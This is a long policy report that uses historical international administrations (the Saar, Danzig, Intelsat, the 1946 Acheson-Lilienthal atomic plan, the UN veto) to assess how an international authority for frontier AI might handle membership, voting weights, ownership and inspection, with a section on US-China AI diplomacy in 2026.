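# What an International Authority Needs to Run a Powerful Technology Project

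## What international administration means, for a territory and for a technology

International administration is the government of a territory, or the management of a project, by a body that answers to several states instead of one. States have used it since at least 1815, when the Congress of Vienna made Cracow a free city so that none of the surrounding great powers would have it. Between the world wars, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, governed the Saar Basin on the Franco-German border and oversaw the Free City of Danzig, today's Gdańsk. In 1999 the UN took over governing Kosovo and East Timor. States have tried the same with technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body to own atomic energy, but it was never created. From 1964 a growing group of states jointly ran a satellite network, Intelsat. Some researchers now want states to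 do the same with the most advanced artificial intelligence, because they fear that one country could use it against the others, or because they doubt that any single company or government can develop it safely.

Administering bodies have had titles such as commission, mission, office and organisation. In this report, "authority" covers all of them, and "mandate" means the text that gives an authority its powers and sets their limits and duration.

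Lawyers define international administration in two ways. On the narrow definition, an international organisation must govern in place of the state, as the UN did in Kosovo. The wide definition also includes cases where local governments stay in office under an international official's supervision, as in Bosnia after 1995. Sicilianos argues for the wide definition in *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies*, a report to a learned society of international lawyers. It covers any exceptional regime where an international body exercises public authority "in place of or within a State". Danzig also fits only the wide definition, since its own elected government ran the city while a League of Nations commissioner supervised.

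### Governing, running and inspecting

For a comparison with AI, it helps to sort international authorities by what they do. Some govern a territory, which means making laws, running courts and police, and taxing the people who live there. Others run a joint project, which means owning equipment, hiring staff, and sharing or selling the product. Intelsat, for example, owned satellites but made no laws. A third kind only inspects what states and their companies do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, counts nuclear material in plants that belong to others. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have both owned the dangerous plants and inspected for secret ones.

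A joint project demands much more trust than an inspectorate. Rival states can accept inspection while each keeps its own programme, and a state that expels the inspectors still has its plants. In a joint project, they must place the technology itself under shared control, and a state that leaves loses any facilities on other members' soil but keeps those on its own.

Most international authorities over territory rest on consent. Sicilianos describes the usual procedure: the parties agree to let the UN govern for a stated purpose, and a UN body, normally the Security Council, puts their agreement into effect by resolution. The Council can also impose an administration under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding measures to keep the peace. An AI authority would need the consent of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each could veto a Council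 resolution imposing one.

Members would have to agree on the details. They need a way to vote. Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more than others', for example because they have invested more. A supermajority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds, and a veto lets one member block a decision alone. Members also need a head, and a vacancy rule for when the office is empty or they cannot agree on a successor. They need some leverage over the host state, where the authority has staff, buildings or data centres, because that state could seize them. They need verification, meaning ways to check that the others keep the agreement. Finally, they need terms for the handover, the transfer of powers and assets to whoever follows.

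### Why states give up control

The legal scholar Ralph Wilde identified two purposes of international administration, and Sicilianos adopts his classification. One is to deal with a problem of sovereignty, where the parties dispute which local actors should hold power. The other is to deal with a problem of governance, where outsiders object to how the local actors use their power or find that those actors cannot use it at all.

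The dispute over Leticia, a river town in the Amazon, was purely about sovereignty. Peruvian forces had occupied the town, which belonged to Colombia, and a League of Nations commission governed it in 1933 and 1934 while the two states negotiated. Nobody claimed that Colombians were unable to run it. In East Timor in 1999, the problem was mainly governance. Wilde (2001), in *From Danzig to East Timor and Beyond*, cites a UN panel that explained the UN's sweeping powers there and in Kosovo by the absence of any local authority able to function. Kosovo had both problems, since its final status was also in dispute.

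The governance problem should be called "perceived" because someone has to declare the local government a failure, usually someone more powerful than the people concerned. Wilde's later book places international administration in the tradition of colonial trusteeship. States without advanced AI industries could make a similar complaint about an authority that two or three powers had designed for everyone's benefit.

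Both purposes appear in the case for an AI authority, and they call for different kinds of institution. An authority created because the United States and China each fear the other's control of AI would mainly need to hold the technology and favour neither side, so a fairly passive caretaker might do. One created because developers cannot make the systems safe would have to be better at that work than they are. An authority with both tasks would need to be neutral and have first-rate engineers.

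Nine cases bear most closely on the question, seven of them territories and two of them technologies.

| Case | Dates | Head | Armed force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saar Basin | 1920–1935 | Five-member League commission | Yes: international troops for the final vote | Germany regained it after a plebiscite |
| Danzig | 1920–1939 | League High Commissioner, beside a local government | No | Germany invaded and annexed it |
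| Tangier | 1925–1956, with a Spanish occupation in 1940–1945 | Administrator, under a committee of consuls | No | Newly independent Morocco took it back |
| Trieste | 1947–1954 | A governor, whom the Security Council never managed to appoint | None of its own: British, American and Yugoslav troops held the territory | Italy and Yugoslavia divided it |
| Eastern Slavonia | 1996–1998 | UN Transitional Administrator | Yes | Croatia resumed control |
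| Kosovo | From 1999 | UN Special Representative | Yes, under separate NATO command | Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and took over most powers; the UN mandate has no end date |
| Bosnia | From 1995 | High Representative | Yes, under separate command | The founding agreement sets no end date |
| Intelsat | 1964–2001 | At first an American company as manager, later a Director General | No | Its members privatised it |
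| Atomic Development Authority | Proposed in 1946 | None | No | The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to create it |

Sicilianos dates the international administration of Eastern Slavonia to 1994–1996, but later dates are better supported. Wilde cites a peace agreement of November 1995, a Security Council resolution of January 1996 and a UN chronology of the mission from January 1998. Sicilianos also points out that the UN's early plans for permanent regimes in Trieste and Jerusalem were never carried out, and that its missions in Kosovo and East Timor were transitional from the start.

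### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as new ones are released. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, though definitions vary in how high they set the bar. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, often counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, extra duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

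The case for learning from territories starts with a similarity between disputes over territory and disputes over a powerful technology. In both, each claimant wants sole control and will not leave it to a rival. This makes room for a third party, which each claimant prefers to its rivals.

A standard bargaining argument from the study of war makes the last condition exact. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, and side A believes that it would win an open contest with probability *p* and that the contest itself would do it damage worth *c*. A will accept an authority only if its share under that authority is worth more than *p* − *c*. The same holds for B, with B's own beliefs and expected damage. If A puts its chances at 80 percent, B puts its own at 50 percent, and each expects damage of 0.1, then A wants more than 0.7 and B more than 0.4. These demands add up to more than the prize, so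 no authority can satisfy both. If each side instead expects damage of 0.2, perhaps because both have come to think the race itself dangerous, the demands fall to 0.6 and 0.3, and a deal is possible. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that agreement depends on how sure each side is of winning and how much it fears the race. Trust matters so much because a share under the authority is worth something only if the authority will honour it.

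Governing an AI model differs from governing a territory because model weights can be copied. While the League governed the Saar, Germany could not govern it too. But a member of an AI project could copy the weights or secretly train a rival model, and the authority would no longer have sole control of the technology. Compute is much more like land, because large data centres stay in one place, draw enormous amounts of power and run on chips that few firms can make. The territorial cases therefore probably teach more about who should control the machines than about who should control a finished model.

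A territory also has inhabitants, who can strike, riot, evade taxes or vote, and an authority spends much of its effort on them. An AI project would avoid most of that work. But inhabitants can also settle a dispute, as in the Saar, where both claimants had agreed in advance to a vote by the people who lived there. An AI project has no such electorate, because its decisions could affect everyone on earth and nobody has a ready method of asking them. Unlike a territory, most frontier AI belongs to private companies, so an authority would have to take over or contract with firms as well as satisfy governments.

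The Saar's mandate ran for fifteen years, but AI now changes within months. A fifteen-year AI mandate written in 2011 would have predated both the 2012 image-recognition results that set off the deep learning boom and the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. Its drafters could not have named the technology they were supposed to control. A mandate with fixed technical definitions would need revision almost at once, by members who might by then have fallen out.

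Intelsat and the atomic authority avoid some of these objections but raise others. Satellite telephony was profitable and useful, but it did not promise its owner dominance over other states. Atomic energy did, but the atomic authority never operated, so its history provides evidence about negotiation but not about administration.

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of an authority's features. If seven features matter, and each can be present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations. The features were also not assigned at random. Sicilianos observes that political circumstances and the needs of the moment produced a tailored regime each time, which means that politics shaped the design as well as the outcome.

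Great-power politics may explain much of the record of international administration better than the terms of the mandates do. The League of Nations oversaw the Saar and Danzig in the same years, while Germany claimed both. Its role in the Saar ended with an orderly vote in 1935, and its role in Danzig ended with a German invasion in 1939. Design may explain the difference, since only the Saar had an agreed date and procedure for ending the arrangement. Timing may also explain it, since Germany was still rearming in 1935 but was ready to fight by 1939. The administration of Eastern Slavonia, often counted as a success, began after Croatia's army had retaken other Serb-held regions by force, which left the local Serbs with little to bargain with.

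The evidence is also thin because scholars know the legal structure of the interwar zones far better than their daily practice, as Ross (2024) notes in *International zones in global urban history*. The cases can show how a particular arrangement worked under strain, such as a veto over an appointment or a police force without an army behind it, but they don't provide a recipe. An arrangement that failed between two middling powers over a port deserves suspicion when proposed for two great powers and a technology that both regard as decisive.

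### The diplomatic position in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, no international body had power over the development of frontier AI. None could license or stop a training run, or inspect one without the developer's consent. The European Union came closest, because its Commission can demand information about general-purpose models on the European market, evaluate them and fine their makers. But these powers govern sales in Europe and give the Commission no say over what a laboratory in California or Hangzhou trains.

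At the UN, governments discuss AI in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence. Neither body can bind a state or a company. In the summer of 2026, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the Dialogue's first session, with the panel's first report to inform them (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

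The United States and China have dealt with each other directly. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not confined to systems that outperform humans at nearly everything. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the new dialogue as their first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical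 experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it gives neither government the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

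Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its own formal session that month.

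The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also covers only the use of AI in war, not its development.

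In Shenzhen, the United States opposed limits on developing the technology. VOA quotes Trump as declaring the country opposed to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Some in Congress do want limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the executive negotiates for the country, and it was intensifying the competition with China while it talked. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

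A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments match their policies to their stated aims.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. The announcement is consistent with the previous day's speech if Trump objects to rules from a wider international body but not to a bargain between two presidents. On that reading, a pact with Beijing is conceivable, but an authority that answers to many states is much less so. Trump also said in the briefing that his government would not let American companies build data centres outside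 the United States. If that policy holds, any international project that relies on those companies' new data centres would have to be hosted in the United States.

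## Who joins and how votes are weighted: Intelsat and its proposed copy for AGI

The state with the best technology is the hardest member to recruit, because it may be able to build the project alone. If it does join, it will expect votes to match its strength. The other states will worry about paying for a project in which the leading state can outvote them on everything. An authority therefore needs a voting rule that lets the leading state decide most questions but lets the others block it on the few that matter most to them.

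The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that every major voting system is unsatisfactory, mainly because quick decisions are hard to combine with protection for each member. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the usual trade-offs. States readily join a body that requires unanimity, but such a body decides slowly. Majority rule with one vote per state is quicker, but powerful states stay away. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but gives weaker ones less protection. The survey suggests that the International Seabed Authority, created to manage deep-sea mining, failed to bring in the United States because its votes are not weighted.

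Intelsat is the best test of weighted voting for a new technology, because its strongest member did not need the others' engineers.

### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and its government controlled the rockets. A 1962 law provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a mandate to set up a global satellite system with other countries. COMSAT was formed in February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). It raised $200 million from investors in June 1964 and had ordered its first satellite before any other country signed up.

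The United States committed itself to a joint system before consulting any foreign government, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race that would also impress the poorer countries the Soviet Union was courting, and a network imposed by America would have undermined that. The likely alternative was a private monopoly under AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T was planning lower-orbit satellites that needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served the busy routes to Europe. The United States did not need foreign engineering, but a global network required other countries' consent for ground stations on their soil and for radio frequencies, which an international body allotted by one vote per country.

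European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, found that their technology was not good enough, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. They had little leverage because Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979, and from 1965 a US presidential directive barred launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. They gained access to the technology, a vote and a promise to renegotiate. The US insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

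American negotiators kept the UN out because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there and developing countries to demand one vote per country. They explained to Soviet officials why it was "inevitable" that the country that had pioneered the technology should have the main influence in the early years (the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*). The interim agreements opened for signature in August 1964, two years after the American law.

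### How Intelsat's votes worked

Each member's quota set its share of the costs and its votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimated telephone traffic, counting international routes and long domestic ones such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. The United States began with 61 percent, according to the annex in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought gives 60.1 percent, which looks like a slip, since the annex's quotas add up to 100 percent only if the American figure is 61. The fifteen European signatories together held 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held the other 8.5 percent.

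A committee of the larger members and groups of smaller ones governed the system. It tried to act unanimously, but when it couldn't, it decided most things by a majority of votes cast, so the US could carry an ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, however, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. To reach the required 73.5 points, the US needed 12.5 from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

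Europe's power to block the most urgent decisions weakened after sixty days. If no decision had been reached by then, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for four of the fourteen kinds of decision, as far as they concerned the early programme: the type of satellite for global coverage, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2) together held exactly 8.5 points, so if all three sided with Washington, the Europeans could delay the programme for two months but not stop it. Britain, the second-largest member, held 8.4 points, just too few to meet the lower requirement on its own. A united Europe could block the other ten kinds of decision indefinitely, including those on the price of satellite use and COMSAT's fee.

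Even for ordinary decisions, the committee could meet only if the members present held at least 8.5 points more than the largest member. If every European stayed away, Canada, Australia and Japan could still supply the extra votes, again with exactly the 8.5 points needed.

New members changed this balance. The treaty capped their combined quotas at 17 percent and reduced everyone else's in proportion, so the American share could fall no lower than 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6, which preserved the US majority and veto. At the cap, Europe would have had 25.3 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan together only 7.1, too few to supply the 8.5 the US needed on their own. The newcomers' 17 points would have more than covered the 12.5 it needed, so the US would not have needed European consent whenever the newcomers sided with it.

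In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously, as Forethought notes. The weights may still have mattered, because members who know how a vote would go often settle beforehand. But there are few cases that show what happens when a minority uses its blocking power against a determined leader.

The United States also exercised control through COMSAT, which both cast the American vote and managed the system. COMSAT prepared the budgets, ran the satellites and chose most contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. In return, the other members' industries were to receive contracts in rough proportion to the members' quotas when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. Members could also use inventions from the contracted work without paying royalties. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* shows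 that American planners had from early on sought a chance for foreign industry to compete.

### How the Americans lost control

The interim agreements required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. This was a concession to the Europeans, who would be in a stronger position later if the American lead shrank, as everyone expected. The United States accepted because it cared most about the early decisions, above all the use of satellites in a fixed position over the equator, which could serve poorer countries with simpler ground stations. It got the satellites it wanted, and the system covered all the inhabited continents in 1969.

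The US negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview that Intelsat had about 69 members by then, and that they wanted an international organisation instead of an American-dominated one. He conceded that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for its first six years (COMSAT History Project). Japan and Australia, which the Americans had brought in as a counterweight, proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970.

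The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, and COMSAT lost the management of Intelsat after a transition that lasted until 1979. On the new board of about twenty governors, no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. A decision of substance needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them or all governors but three, whatever their shares, under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). With 40 percent, the US could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but the other governors could still overrule it unless at least three of them took its side. An assembly in which every state had one vote decided on amendments to the treaty.

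Intelsat worked while the United States, its strongest member, wanted partners and the other members had no alternative. It kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communication for more than a decade. Alternatives then emerged: Europe's regional system began work in the early 1980s, President Reagan permitted American competitors in 1984, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also removed the United States' original reason for sharing. Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company in July 2001, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

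### The proposed copy: "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill takes early Intelsat as his model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants a group of mostly democratic countries to develop AGI together, and then superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do people's work more cheaply than they can, at any level of expertise. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further, and MacAskill expects many details of his proposal to be wrong.

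The proposed AGI project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out will make it easier for China to join. Taiwan, China and large companies could join later as ordinary members, but the companies would have no votes.

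Equity in the project would determine how profits and votes are divided. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages to help pay for successive training runs.

The founders hope to restrain even states they are unwilling to give much of a vote, so a country could be in good standing without joining. It would have to verifiably refrain from training AI above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission, and it could not attack members, including by hacking. In return, it could buy access to the project's released models, trade in AI products and receive its share of the profits. The members would also promise not to use AI against its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of any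 newly valuable resources. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would always have. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values and loyalties that developers train into it, deploying a model, and releasing its weights. They also include refusing a new member, judging whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. Budgets are not on the list, although Intelsat required more than a simple majority to approve its own. With its 52 percent share, the United States could therefore decide how fast the project grows, within a safety policy that two thirds of the votes must approve.

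### What the United States could do alone

MacAskill gives two versions of the two-thirds rule. In his summary, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. He gives no reason for the difference, which may be an oversight, but whether the other founders have any power at the start depends on which version applies.

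If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, just above the 66.7 percent they need. They could overrule every other country, but only if all nine voted together or they found votes elsewhere. This limits American power, but the limit depends on voters holding all the equity. Much of the equity might carry no votes, because companies get none for the shares they buy and nobody can vote unsold shares. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing would carry votes, because the draft ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries may not be members.

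| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | What the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (100 points) | 52.0% | 14.7 more points |
| The founders' and all 23 points for sale, bought by countries (90 points) | 57.8% | 8 more points |
| The founders' and that of countries in good standing (77 points) | 67.5% | Nothing more |
| The founders' only (67 points) | 77.6% | Nothing more |

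With 52 points of voting equity, the United States could make major decisions alone as long as countries holding no more than 78 points could vote, because 52 is two thirds of 78. If only the founders voted at first, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points before the United States needed anyone's agreement. The draft treaty would let it prevent that, since refusing a new member is itself a major decision. It could turn away countries and sell to companies instead, strip a country of its good standing, or rewrite the treaty.

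The version in the summary closes this gap. The United States would need at least five other founders for any major decision, however few shares had been sold, and any four founders could block one. The four Five Eyes partners could therefore block a decision together, as could the four countries from the chip supply chain. But all eight are American allies, and most depend on the United States for their defence. Four of them would have to be willing to oppose it on a question it considered vital.

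Intelsat's drafters avoided the problem by requiring a fixed number of votes beyond the largest member's own. If MacAskill's treaty required the largest member's vote plus 12.5 percentage points, and only the founders voted, the US would need 90.1 percent of the votes. It would have to win more than half of the votes held by the other eight founders, and it could not act alone however much equity remained unsold.

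No version of the plan lets the other members act without the United States. Even voting together, they would have 48 percent, too little for an ordinary decision. They could at most stop a misuse of the project, and could not order a pause that the United States opposed. The plan also puts kill switches in the data centres and divides the model weights among the founders, which might give the other members more leverage than their votes do.

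### Whether the founders would join

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to share the project. Other countries would help with the cost, their researchers might be more willing to take part, and the chip-making countries could promise to supply the project first. Because countries in good standing pay nothing, the United States would pay about 58 percent of the cost if buyers took up all the equity on sale, which is also when its control would be weakest. If nobody bought any, it would pay about 78 percent.

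Allies could also apply pressure by withholding chip-making machines, closing their markets or building a rival project, and MacAskill even mentions strikes on data centres. He accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe an intelligence explosion is near. In such an explosion, AI would speed up its own development so much that years of progress would happen in months. He adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States.

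This last argument is weaker than it looks. The US would give up little because it would keep control of almost everything, and under the draft-treaty version it would give up almost nothing at first. The more decisions the allies' votes can actually block, the more control Washington gives up by joining. MacAskill also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology, like electricity, than to expect an intelligence explosion. In that case, the plan's main attraction would be sharing the cost, but American companies already raise enormous sums privately. In Shenzhen, Trump declared his opposition to "globalist regulation", so Washington would have to change its position substantially to accept the plan.

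Even a small vote is better for allied governments than having no say, which is what they would get if the United States built AGI alone. The Europeans reasoned similarly about Intelsat in 1964. But the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that nobody can currently replace, which gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than any European country had over satellites. Forethought expects dependence on ASML to make a deal more attractive to both sides but slower to negotiate.

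### China, the rest of the world and the higher stakes

The plan leaves China out of the founding group because MacAskill presumes that the US would not agree to include it. He acknowledges that a UN-led project would be more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He replies that a UN project is less feasible and could stall in the Security Council, and that China could still join later or accept the benefits of good standing.

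Those are poor terms for a country with a strong AI industry. To be in good standing, China would have to stop its own frontier training in exchange for restricted access to models that its main rival controlled. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale and became the second-largest shareholder, the nine founders could outvote it. By the bargaining argument above, China would accept only if it thought that it was unlikely to win a race or that the race itself was very dangerous.

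The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small. But the Soviet Union had little reason to compete, because it lagged in satellite communication and most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China has strong reasons to compete in AGI, so the Soviet case is not very reassuring.

Most of the world would have almost no voice, because the nine founders contain less than a tenth of its population. MacAskill himself calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to control by a single country. The equity for countries in good standing would spread some of the gains, but if 190 countries qualified, the half of it divided equally would give each only about 0.026 percent of the shares. The founders could also take this equity away by a major decision, which under the draft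 treaty the United States could at first make alone.

Critics can also object that AGI, unlike satellites, could make one country dominant. Forethought agrees that AGI would matter far more, economically and militarily, but argues that larger gains make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth an enormous amount, and that a small group of close allies could manage the military secrets. It also suggests that AI might one day monitor whether members were using the models for military purposes.

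The argument from larger gains works for small allies but less well for the United States. A president who believed that AGI would bring lasting dominance would be giving up far more than the share of telephone revenue at stake in Intelsat. The bargain is also harder because in 1964 the United States gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway, whereas its lead in AGI might grow, as Forethought concedes. In that case it would have little reason to promise a renegotiation. MacAskill's treaty does include such a promise, with a deadline.

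### The veto bargain of 1945

When no single state clearly leads, states will probably strike a different bargain. The founders of the United Nations faced this situation in 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both indispensable and neither would let the other outvote it.

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China settled most of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, before the wider conference in San Francisco. The US Congress had made clear that it required a veto, and if the United States had one, the Soviet Union would need one too. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin committed the Soviet Union to joining the UN and demanded a veto for the great powers. For these reasons, *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, considers some form of veto close to inevitable. The note is based on about twenty hours of research and no outside expert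 has reviewed it, but the American and Soviet demands support its conclusion.

The choice of veto holders was less certain. Churchill wanted France as a permanent member of the Security Council to balance American influence in the Western camp, and France had to be persuaded to accept the seat. AI negotiators may face similar requests, and a middling power could gain a permanent veto because a stronger one wants an ally.

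The smaller states also had a check on the great powers. The original Security Council had five permanent and six elected members, and a decision needed seven votes. The great powers therefore had to win over at least two elected members, and any five elected members could block them. Each permanent member could also block a decision, but none could pass one alone. Under Intelsat's interim rules, by contrast, the United States could pass ordinary decisions without anyone's support.

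The veto kept both superpowers in the United Nations. Although it did not apply to procedural matters, they were soon using it on subjects well outside war and peace, and the Security Council achieved little for much of the Cold War. In 1946 they also fell out over whether the veto should protect a state that broke the rules on atomic energy. In a joint AI project, the United States and China would probably each demand a veto, since neither would accept being outvoted by the other. The project could then stall whenever they disagreed about deploying a model.

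A veto is also very hard to remove, since the states that hold it must agree to give it up. All five permanent members must accept any amendment to the UN Charter, and the five amendments adopted so far, all between 1965 and 1973, dealt with the UN's growing membership. The UN had planned a conference for 1955 to reconsider the Charter, but it never took place. By contrast, Intelsat's members set a date for renegotiating their votes and roughly kept to it, so the American share fell within nine years.

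## What the authority must own and what it can only inspect

Votes matter only over things the authority controls. It could own the technology, or leave it with states and companies and inspect them. The American government studied this choice in early 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Its advisers concluded that inspection would fail unless an international body also owned the most dangerous plants.

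Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee in charge, which gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the consultants. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall that they had expected only to list the options, but that after a month of study all five agreed on the essentials of a plan. Historians call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

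### Why inspection alone would fail

Nuclear power and nuclear bombs need the same materials and much of the same industry. A state that promised to produce only electricity could therefore switch to bombs, and its neighbours would have only its promise to rely on. Because the bomb is especially devastating in a surprise attack, they would fear a secret switch and so have a reason to begin secret work of their own. The consultants thought this suspicion would break an agreement even if nobody had meant to cheat at the start.

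Inspectors would also have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. They would need to know as much as the people they inspected, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. An agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind.

The consultants worried even more about the people involved. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Able scientists would not want the dreary job, and the host country would resent foreigners whose every question implied it was cheating.

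The estimate of 300 looks far too high today. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the world's declared nuclear plants with a few hundred inspectors, who rely heavily on cameras and seals. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared sites, and the inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's work is also easier because few countries enrich uranium or extract plutonium. This fits the consultants' view that inspection could work once something else had reduced the number of things to inspect.

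### What the Atomic Development Authority would have owned

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own or run every activity that could take a state most of the way to a bomb. These "dangerous" activities were mining uranium and thorium, producing material that could explode, and researching atomic explosives. States and companies would keep the "safe" ones, such as medicine and research with radioactive isotopes, under licence and light inspection.

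Barnard and colleagues could draw this line because uranium was the only natural substance able to sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield explosive material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. They admitted that control would be vastly harder if anyone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also considered fusion, which powers the sun, and judged it out of reach on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb only six years later, but a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite it, so uranium remained indispensable.

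Power stations were harder to classify. The consultants hoped to make their fuel safe by denaturing it, or mixing in a similar isotope that would spoil it as an explosive and be hard to remove. Readers questioned this within two weeks of publication, according to the Department of State press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, gathered a group of its scientists, who found that denaturing helped but could not make a system of control safe by itself. It later proved a weak barrier for plutonium. The line between safe and dangerous therefore depended on a technical judgement that could change, and the consultants wanted an authority flexible enough to redraw it.

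Ownership would also provide a clear warning. If only the authority could mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, a state that opened its own mine or plant would be breaking the agreement, and inspectors would not have to prove that it intended to build bombs. Other states would learn of the breach early enough to respond.

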